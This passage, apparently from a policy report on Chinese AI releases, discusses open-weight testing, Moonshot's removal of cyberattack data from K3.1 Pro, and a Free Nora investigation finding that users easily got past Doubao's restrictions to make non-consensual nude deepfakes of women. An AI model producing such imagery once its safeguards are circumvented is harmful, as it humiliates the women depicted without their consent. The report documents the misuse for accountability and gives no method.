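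Open weights also have safety benefits. Outsiders can test a fixed version of the model without the developer's permission, repeat one another's experiments and examine its internal calculations. They can measure how it behaves with its refusals removed, as the Apertus developers did. With a closed model, outsiders can usually test only the whole service, including its filters, and the company can change that service without telling them.

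Some testing can happen before a company publishes a model's weights. Moonshot made K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave UK AISI and CAISI a few days to test the model while Moonshot could still change its plans. Concordia also describes the release of GLM-5.3 as staged. Zhipu and MiniMax published the weights of GLM-5 and M2.5 at launch, although users had already tried GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha.

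Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge before or during training, so that the protection is part of the weights. In October, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

### The investigation into Doubao

On 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve, the Chinese feminist group Free Nora, also written NORA, published an investigation on WeChat into Doubao. The group found that users could easily get around the app's restrictions on sexual images. ChinaTalk reports that channels on the messaging service Telegram were full of explicit images made with Doubao from pictures of users' female relatives and acquaintances. Some people used Chinese shopping sites to sell instructions for making them.

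The group called this "digital public shaming" of ordinary women, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Digital public shaming’*. The women had not agreed to the use of their faces, and many may not know the images exist.

ChinaTalk reported that Doubao had apparently become Chinese users' preferred tool for making pornographic deepfakes, but gave no count of images or victims. Doubao was China's most popular chatbot, so it would probably attract more misuse than its rivals even if its safeguards were equally good. ByteDance had released Doubao 2.0 only days earlier, so most of the images probably predate it, and the investigation is evidence about the app's existing safeguards rather than the new model.

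According to ChinaTalk, such images clearly violate two sets of Chinese rules. The rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for media that AI has generated or altered, require face-editing services to tell users to get the consent of the person shown. The rules on generative AI services prohibit obscene content and require providers to act when they find illegal material. The labeling requirements that the internet regulator had been enforcing that week would not solve this problem, because a fake nude image humiliates the woman in it even if it is labeled.

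Free Nora said it had complained repeatedly to the Cyberspace Administration and received no response. ByteDance did not respond to the group or to the *South China Morning Post*. Neither the regulator nor the company appears to have answered publicly since.

Caixin's *China Grapples With Its Own Epidemic of Deepfake Porn and Fraud* (2026) reported in January that a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's Grok had already alarmed the regulators. In April, police announced that they had detained eight people in Zhejiang province over AI-made pornography, according to The Straits Times' *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI in China* (2026). The investigation began with a report from a fan of Chinese comics.

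OECD's *AI 'Undressing' Technology Fuels Criminal Industry in China* (2026) describes further arrests of people who sold tools for making fake nude images. Both cases targeted people who made or sold such material, not ByteDance.

ByteDance has restricted its products quickly in other cases. It turned off image generation in Cici, another of its AI apps, after a journalist asked about pornography made with the app, according to 404 Media's *4chan Is Using TikTok Owner ByteDance's Hidden AI App to Generate Porn*. It had also restricted the use of real faces in Seedance 2.0 before the Doubao investigation appeared.

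### Did the holiday deadline shorten testing?

There is no direct evidence that developers skipped safety tests to release models before Lunar New Year. No developer has published a testing schedule, and no employee is known to have said that their company skipped tests for this reason. ChinaTalk compares the holiday to a launch deadline but does not mention any effect on testing.

The strongest indirect evidence comes from Seedance 2.0. ByteDance suspended some features only after users of the limited release found that the model could imitate a real person's voice. More internal testing might have revealed this earlier, but developers often miss problems that users find, even without a deadline.

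Other evidence suggests that lack of time was not the main reason for the missing safety tests. MiniMax had time to compare M2.5 with Opus 4.6, which was only a week old. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had weak safeguards even though Zhipu and Moonshot released them in June and July, months after the holiday.
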